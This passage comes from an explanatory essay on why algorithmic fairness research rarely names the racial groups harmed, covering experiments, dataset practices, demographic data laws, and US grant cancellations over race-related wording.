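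A second experiment, with 164 white New Yorkers, gives firmer evidence. Participants read that the state's prison population was either about 40% or about 60% Black, then said whether they would have signed a petition against stop-and-frisk, a police program of street searches. Of those who read the 40% figure, 33% said yes, compared with 12% of those who read the 60% figure. Those who read the higher figure were also more worried about crime, which accounted for part of the difference. This petition was hypothetical, however, so nobody had to act on their answer.

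Other researchers have had mixed results. *Structurally unjust*, a 2024 paper by psychologists at three American universities, lists four further studies from 2007 to 2019 in which such information increased support for punitive policies and two in which it had no effect. It also cites research suggesting that Black Lives Matter increased white Americans' awareness of discrimination and their support for remedies. But the protests gave people stories, causes and demands as well as statistics, so they are a poor comparison for a table of error rates.

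Backlash also occurs in public health. In 2022, Allison Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues reported that white Americans who read about racial disparities in COVID-19 became less afraid of the disease and less supportive of safety precautions. The text described the lasting inequalities behind the disparities, so explaining the cause does not always prevent such a reaction. Self-interest may account for part of the reaction, since white readers could infer that their own risk was lower.

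Readers' existing beliefs about racism may matter too. *Structurally unjust* reports that white Americans who see racism as a matter of laws and institutions, not just prejudiced individuals, are more likely to perceive racial inequality in criminal justice. These beliefs, along with how much people favor social hierarchy, also predict support for policies that affect the disparity. But the researchers measured these beliefs and did not try to change them. People who already hold a structural view probably differ from others in their politics and education, so the finding doesn't show that reading a paragraph about structural racism would change people's views.

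### An experiment that would separate the names

The studies varied different things, and none of them varied only whether a report named the group.

| Study | Group | Company | Cause | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and Buolamwini | Named | Named for some products | Not the subject | Whether the first audit had covered the company |
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Named | Not named in the paper | Named | Nothing, since there was no comparison group |
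| Hetey and Eberhardt | Named for everyone | None involved | Not given | The share of prisoners who were Black |
| *Structurally unjust* | Named for some or all | None involved | Not given | The size of the disparity, or whether readers saw it at all |

In two of its three studies, *Structurally unjust* compares people who saw a racial disparity with people who received no information about one. This is closer to a test of naming, but it isn't the same, because someone who reads about "a protected group" still learns that a disparity exists. No published experiment appears to have given readers the same finding with and without the name of the people harmed. The experiments in the table recruited only white participants, so they can't show how Black readers respond. They also don't show how engineers, reviewers or officials would respond, and these are the people most likely to act on a fairness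 paper.

Researchers could test this with the invented tenant-screening study that illustrated the reporting standard. They would write 12 versions of the abstract, all with the same error rates and proposed remedy. Each version would call the people harmed "a protected group", "a racial minority" or "Black tenants". The versions would also differ in whether they named a fictional company and whether they explained what had distorted the eviction records. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random.

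Afterward, engineers would divide a fixed budget between collecting more data, changing what the software predicts and replacing it with human review. Housing officials would decide whether to buy the software. Everyone would also say who had been harmed, because a name can't affect readers who didn't notice it. The researchers would report Black and white participants' answers separately, so they would recruit enough of each.

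If about half the participants would normally reject the software, detecting a 10-point difference between two ways of naming the group would take roughly 390 people for each, or about 1,200 in total. Testing whether explaining the cause changes the name's effect by 10 points would take about four times as many. Researchers could realistically recruit that many people from the general public, but not that many engineers. With 300 engineers, they could still detect a difference of about 20 points.

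A separate experiment could test the effect of naming companies. Researchers would audit perhaps 60 products, then randomly choose which companies to name publicly. They would privately tell every company which group its product had failed, because withholding this would prolong the harm. They would retest every product six months later on new data, including a task they had not announced. They would count withdrawn products separately from improved ones, then publish the remaining names.

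## Obstacles inside computer science

Researchers can agree that papers should name the people a system harms and still write "protected attribute" in their own. Several habits and incentives in computer science might explain this. Researchers have measured some of the habits, but there is little evidence on whether those habits cause authors to leave out a group's name.

### What influential papers value

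In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. (Birhane also led *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, with a different team.) The 2022 study recorded every quality that authors presented as desirable in more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions.

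| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Justice, autonomy or respect for persons | 0% |

Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need that the work might meet, and only 4 rigorously explained how the work would meet one. Ninety-eight, including papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images, did not mention possible harm.

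Of these values, generalization probably discourages naming racial groups the most. If reviewers admire methods that work everywhere, a result about "groups" will seem more important than a result about Black defendants. The usual performance measure also weights all predictions equally, so errors on a small group barely affect it.

The counts are fairly reliable for societal need and harm (kappa 0.60 and 0.79) but less so for the individual values (0.45). They also cover machine learning in general, and only up to 2019, the year before NeurIPS first required impact statements. Fairness researchers differ at least in their stated values, since 45% of the FAccT papers that Abdu and colleagues examined appealed to justice. But FAccT grew out of a workshop at NeurIPS, and many of its authors are computer scientists. They may have brought the preference for general results with them, though neither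 study tested this.

Authors can keep a general theorem and still name the group whose treatment prompted it. Reviewers would have to do more and accept careful documentation of harm to one group as a contribution in its own right. FAccT has rewarded criticism of the field's values. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* was one of two winners in the main category of its 2022 distinguished paper awards, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the FAccT2022 distinguished paper awards!* (2022). But the paper is about NeurIPS and ICML, and a FAccT prize does not change what reviewers at those conferences accept.

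### Neutrality mistaken for objectivity

Computer scientists try to be objective, and an author who writes about "group 0" may look more objective than one who writes about racism. Watson-Daniels warns researchers not to assume that race neutrality and scientific objectivity go together, and suggests that this assumption could make color-blind racism more common among scientists. Some people also take any mention of race as a sign that the speaker intends to discriminate, so an author who worries about being seen this way has a reason not to mention it.

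Watson-Daniels makes this point briefly and offers no measurements. The papers that Abdu and colleagues read provide a little evidence for it, since some researchers appealed to objectivity when deciding how to handle race. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru said they used skin type partly because racial labels are unstable and skin type let them describe datasets "more objectively". Another team defended its racial categories by arguing that different coders could apply them reliably.

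But Buolamwini and Gebru still named darker-skinned women, and objectivity can be a reason to name a group. "Darker-skinned women" is more precise than "a protected group", so other researchers can check claims that use the term. Authors and reviewers could correct the confusion about objectivity without new data or money. The tenant-screening experiment could show how much this confusion matters if reviewers also rated how objective each version of the abstract seemed.

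### Race as a column with two values

Few fairness researchers collect their own data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found 118 articles that used Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The next most used were COMPAS (81 articles) and German Credit (35), while more than 100 other datasets appeared only once. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) again lists Adult (48 uses) and COMPAS (30) among the most common. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that researchers still mostly test their methods on one dataset at a time, usually one of these three.

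The COMPAS data have six racial categories, but hardly anyone uses them all. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern found 69 publications that used the data, 59 of which gave enough detail to show how they handled race. Of these, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups and only one kept the data as they were. Fifty-three of the 59 reduced race to two values.

Some researchers have explained why they divide people into only two groups. One paper in Abdu and colleagues' sample compares many fairness methods, some of which accept only two groups, so it codes the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0. Software encourages the same choice. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses two-valued attributes partly because AIF360, a popular fairness toolkit from IBM, supports them for all its methods. Simson and colleagues suspect that convenient methods and the habit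 of comparing scores on standard datasets both contribute, but they call this speculation.

Authors may also stop looking closely at widely used data. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes five standard datasets as well established and says they need no further cleaning. One of them is COMPAS, but ProPublica's two-year file contains the cut-off error that inflates the rearrest rate. Of 22 publications using German Credit, ten reported taking applicants' sex from it, but Simson and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't contain this information.

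Such choices can change a study's conclusions. Nine publications used a Portuguese bank's marketing data in seven ways, varying the version of the data, the protected attribute and how they divided people by age. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models each way and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by fairness had an average correlation of only 0.04, so a model that looked among the fairest under one set of choices could look among the least fair under another. The protected attributes were age, job and marital status, so the correlations may differ for race.

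None of this prevents authors from naming groups, since an author with a column for Black and white defendants can name both. But when a researcher tests a method on three datasets, the results table may list only "COMPAS (race)" and "Adult (sex)", and readers have to look up the coding to learn which group fared worse. In 23 of 262 experiments, Simson and colleagues couldn't even tell which attribute the authors had meant to protect. Researchers have measured the reuse of datasets and the reduction to two groups well, but the effect of these practices on naming is a reasonable guess.

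This obstacle is comparatively easy to remove. Authors can report results for the original categories. When they present a method for only two groups as a matter of "notational convenience," Simson and colleagues want reviewers to press them on whether it works for more. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) offers FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with notes on their sensitive attributes and suggested defaults for preparing them. The defaults at least make the choices visible, although authors can still adopt them without thinking.

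There is some reason to expect change. Simson and colleagues found that most practices were unchanged in papers from 2023, but that many researchers had quickly adopted Folktables, a newer set of US census data. Researchers will evidently switch when a replacement is easy to use. A toolkit that printed each group's name and error rate by default might therefore achieve more than another appeal to authors.

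### What computing students learn

Researchers who have never studied racism may be able to measure a disparity but not explain it. The evidence on whether computing courses leave researchers unprepared in this way is much weaker than the evidence on datasets.

McFadden and Alvarez quote a 2022 study in which Williams and colleagues asked students about the ethics of several medical scenarios. The scenarios came from real events, such as the use of predictive algorithms to allocate care, but the students thought they were hypothetical. Most students recognized bias by race, gender or class as a threat. None clearly identified disabled people as a group that faces its own kinds of discrimination, and only one explicitly warned that such systems could serve eugenics. When the students spoke of "society", they tended to mean doctors, institutions, families and friends, who have traditionally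 had power over disabled people's lives.

These students knew that racial bias exists, so a course that only told them so would add little. They had more trouble noticing an unfamiliar group and seeing whose point of view they had adopted. But the study was mainly about disability, and the quoted results don't show what the students had learned in class. A better test of teaching about racism would ask students to explain the same disparity before and after a course, such as a health-care algorithm giving Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. Researchers could then count how many students mention Black patients, how many mention unequal spending on care, and how many just write "biased data".

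Universities could add courses that combine algorithms with scholarship on racism, and individual professors could start teaching this material without waiting for their universities. McFadden and Alvarez wrote part of their paper as a "crash-course" that defines racism, patriarchy, ableism and other systems of oppression and gives examples of how each affects technology. They don't test whether it changes the papers readers go on to write. Their warning about buzzwords applies to the crash-course too, since a student could memorize the definitions and still be unable to say how racism affected a particular dataset.

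### Where papers about race appear

More than half of the race-focused papers Silva and Oduro found came from three ethics conferences. The table compares these papers with all accepted papers and with those the study classified as about ethics or safety. Some figures in the third column are approximate because they are derived from percentages in the study.

| Conferences | All papers | Ethics and safety papers | Race-focused papers | Race-focused share of ethics and safety papers |
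|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (FAccT, AIES, EAAMO) | 1,708 | 1,510 | 139 | 9% |
| Language processing | 14,605 | 1,590 | 85 | 5% |
| Machine learning | 52,977 | 3,307 | 30 | 0.9% |

The share of papers that focus on race is about 140 times as high at the ethics conferences as at the machine learning ones. Most of this gap exists because few machine learning papers are about ethics or safety. Among papers on these subjects, the ratio falls to about ten. Part of the remaining gap exists because machine learning conferences publish most of the safety papers, which almost never mention race.

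Reviewers may cause part of the gap by rejecting papers about racism as too narrow. This is plausible because reviewers in language processing have criticized papers for studying a language other than English. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers don't see criticizing or repairing a harmful dataset as novel, and that pressure to test on standard datasets keeps those datasets in use. But both their study and Silva and Oduro's examined papers that conferences had accepted, so neither can show what reviewers rejected.

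Authors may also choose the ethics conferences because they expect to find knowledgeable reviewers and interested readers there, even if other conferences aren't hostile to their work. Career pressure could instead lead them to conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, because universities and companies judge researchers partly by their papers there. A doctoral student who needs such a paper may develop a general method and leave a study of Black tenants for later, and so never submit the study that reviewers might have rejected.

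Separating these explanations would require comparing submissions with acceptances. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. A researcher could use them to check whether papers about race receive lower scores than similar papers about, say, privacy, and whether reviewers complain that the papers about race are too specific. This would still miss people who never submitted anything, so interviews would be necessary too.

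Conferences could recruit reviewers who know the scholarship on race and tell other reviewers that a study of one group can be a full contribution. Abdu and colleagues want reviewers, conferences and funders to judge both a paper's technical details and whether its racial categories make sense for the problem it studies. Such changes would probably bring more research on race to machine learning conferences, but they might not make it common to name specific groups. More than half of the race-focused abstracts that Silva and Oduro found refer only to unspecified racial or ethnic minorities.

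### Who does the research

Black researchers are scarce in computer science, particularly at the level where people write papers. *Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community* (Guillory, 2020) reported that Black students in the United States earned more than 4% of bachelor's degrees in computer science but at most 1% of doctorates. These figures, now at least six years old, show a loss after the bachelor's degree that a shortage of interested undergraduates can't explain.

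Guillory, then at the University of California, Berkeley, traces part of this loss to doctoral admissions. Committees favor applicants with research experience, but the 101 historically Black colleges and universities, which award more computer science bachelor's degrees to Black students than 115 leading research universities do, often have less money for research. Ten computer science programs train more than half of the field's US faculty, so their admissions choices affect who teaches at other universities.

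Unpaid research jobs add to the problem. Suppose a department has places for 20 undergraduate researchers, 12 of them unpaid. Only students who can afford to work for nothing will take the unpaid places. If those students also get half of the eight paid places, they will have 16 of the 20, even if nobody discriminates in selection. The median Black family in the United States has about a tenth of the wealth of the median white family, so fewer Black students can afford to work unpaid or to live on a doctoral stipend.

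A field with more Black researchers would probably name Black people more often. Silva and Oduro's count can't test this, because they coded what abstracts said and not who wrote them. Watson-Daniels also cautions that many researchers from racial minorities have trained only in algorithms. Guillory calls it "predatory" to argue for diversity on the grounds that it improves research, because Black people are then valued for what they add to other people's work. On Guillory's account, universities should remove the barriers Black researchers face as a matter of justice, whether or not doing so changes how papers are worded.

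Universities could pay all undergraduate researchers and recruit from historically Black colleges. Guillory lists a dozen of these colleges so that departments can count their connections to them, and suggests that professors review whom they recommended for jobs and places in the past five years. Some programs had already arranged extra income for doctoral students through companies, but applicants without inside contacts rarely knew about it. A newer fellowship from the organization Black in AI Safety & Ethics supports research on this subject in particular, and Silva did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* on it.

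### The cost of raising the subject

Guillory describes discussions in which people refuse to name anti-Blackness or keep debating whether it exists, and compares them to a budget meeting where people argue about whether currency exists. Black students who complain about their departments often take a risk, and may not trust any professor enough to be candid. Black students and faculty also do much of the work of making universities more diverse, which leaves them less time for research.

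These are one researcher's observations, but other evidence suggests that race causes problems at work for many people in technology. McFadden and Alvarez cite a 2020 survey of 1,207 professionals in which 42.6% of people of color reported problems due to their race or ethnicity, compared with 19% of white people. The survey does not show that people suffer for writing about racism.

The best-known case concerns Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*. Silva and Oduro write that Google fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models, although Google called her departure a resignation. The paper covered more than racism, and one dispute can't show how often such work harms researchers' careers. The dispute could still make other researchers cautious, especially because companies have become more involved in research. In Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues' sample, the share of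 papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% a decade later.

Colleagues can reduce some of these burdens by listening to complaints without becoming defensive and by taking over routine work. One of Guillory's examples is arranging the food for meetings of the National Society of Black Engineers. Conferences could also help by requiring anyone who submits a paper with data on people to state whom the system served worst. An author who writes "anti-Black racism" voluntarily may have to defend the choice to raise the subject, but would only be following the rules if naming were required.

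## Obstacles from law, missing data and research funding

A conference could require authors to state whom a system served worst, but many couldn't answer because companies often have no record of their users' race. The law affects whether companies collect one. Fairness researchers don't control these records, the law or government funding. In 2025, US agencies began canceling research grants after searching them for words such as "biases" and "structural racism".

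### Why companies don't know their users' race

In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organizations, mostly technology companies, whose work involved algorithmic fairness. Almost all of them described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Their companies usually knew users' age and gender, but few outside hiring, health care and some financial services knew their race. Most interviewees therefore didn't test their products for racial bias. One interviewee at a social media company said people asked "Where's race?" after every assessment.

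According to the interviewees, privacy teams wanted to collect no more data than a product needed, and a fairness test often didn't count as a need. Lawyers worried that a record of racial disparities could leak or turn up in a lawsuit, especially if the company had no plan for fixing them. Managers expected users to react badly if a company they already distrusted asked about their race. When one social media team asked users for more demographic information, the users wanted to know what the company would then stop showing them. A few companies began collecting limited data in response to public criticism.

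Andrus and colleagues recruited some interviewees through their own professional networks, so the study can explain why companies lack these data but not how many do. It also explains less about academic papers, whose authors mostly reuse public datasets. COMPAS and Adult both record race, so missing data can't explain why an author who tests a method on them writes only "protected attribute".

### Guessing race from names and addresses

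US lenders must record applicants' race for mortgages, but the law almost bars them from asking for it when they offer other kinds of credit. To test those products for discrimination, the lenders in the study followed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, in using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts from the racial makeup of everyone with a given surname and then adjusts for where the person lives:

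P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The lender calculates the product for each racial group, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an invented example with two groups, half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One neighborhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate for the neighborhood gives a ratio of 0.5 × 4 to 0.5 × 1, or 4 to 1, so someone with this surname who lives there has an 80% chance of being Black. If the neighborhood's figures were reversed, the chance would be 20%.

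The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. It also works badly for people whose surname and address are unusual for their group. For example, it will usually classify a Black person as white if they have a surname common among white people and live in a mostly white neighborhood.

These errors can distort an audit. In the invented tenant-screening study, the model wrongly flagged 30 of 100 Black tenants and 80 of 800 white tenants, a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose an auditor has to guess these tenants' race and puts 20 Black tenants in the white group and 20 white tenants in the Black group. If the misplaced tenants have the same error rates as the rest of their actual groups, the auditor will find rates of 26% for the Black group and 10.5% for the white group, a gap of 15.5 points.

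The gap could also grow. The misplaced Black tenants probably live in whiter neighborhoods, and the model might treat them better for that reason. If the model had wrongly flagged only one of those 20, and 29 of the other 80, the auditor would find a gap of about 21 points. An auditor who has only the guesses can't tell which has happened.

The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should guess people's race. One who worked in hiring, where employers usually have self-reported data, was "deeply opposed". Another, at a social media company, would accept it only with users' fully informed consent. Some privacy laws might force a company to show people what it had inferred about them. But a guess can be a better measure than self-reported data when the harm depends on how others perceive someone's race.

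Lenders usually keep their guesses about applicants' race within a compliance team, which tests finished models and sends back any that discriminate. The engineers may therefore learn that a model failed without learning much about whom it harmed. Researchers who use inferred race can still name the group if they describe it accurately, for example as "tenants whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black".

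### European law on racial data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats racial or ethnic origin as a "special category" of personal data, which organizations may not process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age and gender aren't special categories, which helps explain why the interviewees' companies had data on them but not on race. Most interviewees worked in the United States, but their legal teams often followed European standards.

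The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception for finding and correcting bias. At first the exception covered only providers, the organizations that develop a system, and only if the system was "high-risk", as many hiring and credit systems are. An employer that bought such a system couldn't use the exception to test it on its own applicants.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, widened the exception to also cover deployers, the organizations that use a system, and providers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendments came into force on July 27, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change by explaining that deployers' actions can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in other systems, such as software that scores applications for public permits.

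According to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), an organization may use racial data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must protect the data, restrict their reuse, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported in January 2026 that European data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the exception narrow.

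For the newly covered organizations, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amendment allows these organizations to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

These conditions apply to data about individuals, so they shouldn't stop a company from publishing that its software rejected qualified Roma applicants twice as often as others. But a company can't rely on the exception to give outside researchers the underlying records, and once it deletes them, nobody can repeat the analysis. Researchers can sometimes use aggregate statistics instead of individual records, as the audit of Dutch student finance did for migration background.

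### Measuring by race and deciding by race in the United States

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a racial group without sufficient justification.

An auditor can compare a tenant-screening model's error rates for Black and white tenants without changing anyone's score. But if a landlord then accepts Black applicants with lower scores, race affects the decision, and a rejected white applicant could sue the landlord for disparate treatment. Algorithmic reparation carries the same legal risk.

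Measuring a racial disparity carries a different risk, because a rejected Black applicant could use the auditor's figures to support a claim of disparate impact. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to look for racial disparities or use race to correct them. Andrus and colleagues cite congressional testimony that financial institutions were unsure whether they would be liable for disparities they uncovered by collecting demographic data. They also warn that courts might treat some attempts to make an algorithm fairer as discrimination.

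On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability. It told agencies to stop using it as far as the law permits, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB then removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. The agency now holds that the Act never covered disparate impact. NCLC, a consumer law organization, objects that Congress, the courts and regulators had taken the opposite view for 50 years. It is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

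The new rule also restricts lenders' use of race in credit decisions. The law firm Steptoe reports that special-purpose credit programs, which lenders can set up for disadvantaged borrowers, may no longer use race as a condition of eligibility. The CFPB argues that such programs discriminate against the people they exclude.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and much of the older law remains in force. Disparate-impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers many mortgages, and under some state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A lender that adopts a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race can still face a claim of intentional discrimination (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

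Lenders outside housing may now measure racial disparities less, because they have less reason to look for them, or more, because they have less to fear from federal regulators if they find any. Less measurement seems more likely, because companies in less regulated industries told Andrus and colleagues that it was often easier not to collect the data unless outsiders pressed them.

A second order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", followed in July 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples of ideology include unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply these requirements to their contracts. A company that sells to the government might now hesitate to advertise a correction for racial bias, but the order doesn't regulate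 research papers.

### Grants that federal agencies canceled

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much academic computer science in the United States. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz published a report claiming that 3,483 NSF grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist perspectives". The list of grants followed in February 2025. NSF announced new priorities on April 18, 2025, and by April 21 it had canceled more than 400 grants, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). Education Week (2025) reported that slightly more than half of the first canceled grants were on Cruz's list. The total later reached about 1,600 grants, worth more than $1 billion.

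Court documents from July 2026 explain how agencies chose which grants to cancel. Higher Ed Dive reports that NSF took its search terms from Cruz's report and applied general criteria instead of assessing each grant. The terms included "biases" and references to Black men. The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* also lists "discrimination", "prejudice" and "minority". A researcher who wrote "biases" to avoid the word "racism" could therefore still have lost a grant.

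The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, linked some cancellations to particular words. It canceled a grant of nearly $200,000 for research on dementia among Black women because of the term "structural racism", and reinstated it after court orders. NSF didn't say which term led to each cancellation, so the documents don't show how many fairness projects lost money over words about race. Recipients had to guess the reason, and Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of technology, suspected the word "misinformation" in the grant's abstract.

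The government describes the cancellations as an ordinary choice about public spending. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argued that agencies with limited money have to favor some viewpoints, and that new presidents routinely change those priorities. President Biden had favored grants that advanced racial justice, while President Trump regarded DEI programs as "illegal and immoral discrimination". The petition cited earlier cases where the Supreme Court let the government fund some activities and not others.

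Researchers replied that agencies were punishing them for their viewpoints and had sent form letters that didn't explain individual decisions. They also argued, in a complaint published by the legal organization Democracy Forward (2025), that NSF was violating the law because Congress had told it to support underrepresented groups in science. The government's argument is stronger for new grants than for canceled ones, because a researcher whose grant ends halfway through may already have hired staff and recruited participants. NSF told the court that it hadn't considered such losses.

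The researchers have won several rulings. In June 2025, a federal judge ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate grants at the University of California, finding that the DEI-related cancellations probably violated the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) upheld part of that order. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal (ABC News, *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts*, 2026). The lawsuit continues, but it covers only the University of California system.

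Other researchers have had less success. In June 2025, a judge ruled that NIH's directives against DEI were illegal. In August, the Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place but let the grants stay canceled for now, according to the National Law Review. In September, another judge refused to pause NSF's grant cancellations, as Doyle (2025) reports in *Trump's NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants*. In March 2026, the same judge allowed part of that lawsuit to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026).

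The broadest ruling came on July 17, 2026, in a case brought by 23 states. A federal judge in Boston held that agencies can't cancel a grant solely because they changed their priorities after awarding it. But the National Law Review notes that the ruling doesn't restore the money or stop agencies from setting new priorities for future grants. Researchers who want to study racism in algorithms may therefore be able to keep an existing grant but still find it hard to get another.

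### How researchers changed their wording

The clearest changes are in the public summaries of grants. A study of 17,701 new NIH grants found that words related to diversity became 25% less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025, according to BMJ Group. The sharpest fall came between October and November 2024, before Trump took office, so his executive orders can't have caused the whole decline. In 1,967 grants with summaries from both years, these words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words.

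NIH asked for some of the changes. In guidance from March 2025, it told its staff to request new versions of some documents with "the DEI language removed". *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tracked 37,790 continuing grants, using a list of 235 terms that NIH reportedly later used to screen applications. Of the summaries that had contained at least one of these terms, 39.7% contained none a year later, compared with 0.08% the year before.

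Revisions that removed flagged words often removed the names of racial groups too. Black people were still named in 24.6% of revised summaries when every original mention of them shared a sentence with a flagged term, and in 43.9% when at least one mention was in a sentence without a flagged term.

Removing the names of racial or ethnic groups from project summaries changed how NIH classified the research. NIH uses software to sort grants into categories and reports its spending on each, including minority health. Among continuing projects in that category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a group. The projects that left the category kept their funding, but NIH no longer counted them as minority health research.

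It is harder to say whether the research changed too. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name and found that 49 had altered a stated aim concerning the group, while 20 had changed only the wording. But projects that dropped a name were about as likely to register a new clinical trial naming the group as projects with unchanged summaries (6.4% against 6.2%). A fall in naming in papers from these years is therefore poor evidence that researchers have stopped studying a group.

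Researchers may also censor themselves in papers that no agency controls. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, examined 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. After news of the flagged words spread in early 2025, papers from US universities that relied more on federal money became less likely to use one in the context of gender, race or the environment. The drop was 2.5 percentage points relative to papers from less dependent US universities. It was similar when papers that acknowledged federal funding were excluded, so direct pressure from a funder is unlikely to explain it.

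About half of the drop came from papers mainly about one of these subjects, which suggests that some economists changed their topics as well as their vocabulary. However, when Rohner and colleagues followed individual authors and classified them only by their own university, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. The study also combines race with gender and the environment, and economists may respond differently from computer scientists.

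No comparable study of fairness papers appears to exist. Silva and Oduro found that the share of ethics abstracts naming Black communities had not clearly fallen by 2025, but researchers probably began many of those papers before the pressure started. Some universities now check applications for risky words before submitting them. *GrantCheck* describes an AI tool built to help with this.

### What authors can still write

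None of these limits forbids authors from naming a racial group in a paper. NIH's editing rule came closest, but it applied to grant documents.

| Limit | Whom it affects directly | Effect on naming |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's demand to remove "DEI language" | Researchers with NIH grants | Barred some wording in grant documents, but not in papers |
| Keyword searches and canceled grants | Researchers with federal funding | Raise the cost of naming, in grant applications and perhaps in papers |
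| Missing data on race | Companies and outside auditors | Prevents error rates by race, but authors can say whom they suspect the system harms |
| GDPR and AI Act | Organizations that process personal data in the EU | Raise the cost of measuring, but leave the wording of results alone |
| US discrimination law and the April 2025 order | Lenders, employers and agencies | Affect whether companies measure, but leave a paper's wording alone |
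| July 2025 order on "woke AI" | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Leaves a paper's wording alone |

A researcher in Canada who analyzes the COMPAS data without US funding faces almost none of these limits. A doctoral student in California paid from an NSF grant risks more, even after the court rulings. The student's adviser might leave "Black defendants" out of the next grant proposal and restore the phrase in the paper. The paper's readers would then get a clear result, but a funding agency that classifies research by its proposals would have no record that it had funded a study of racism.
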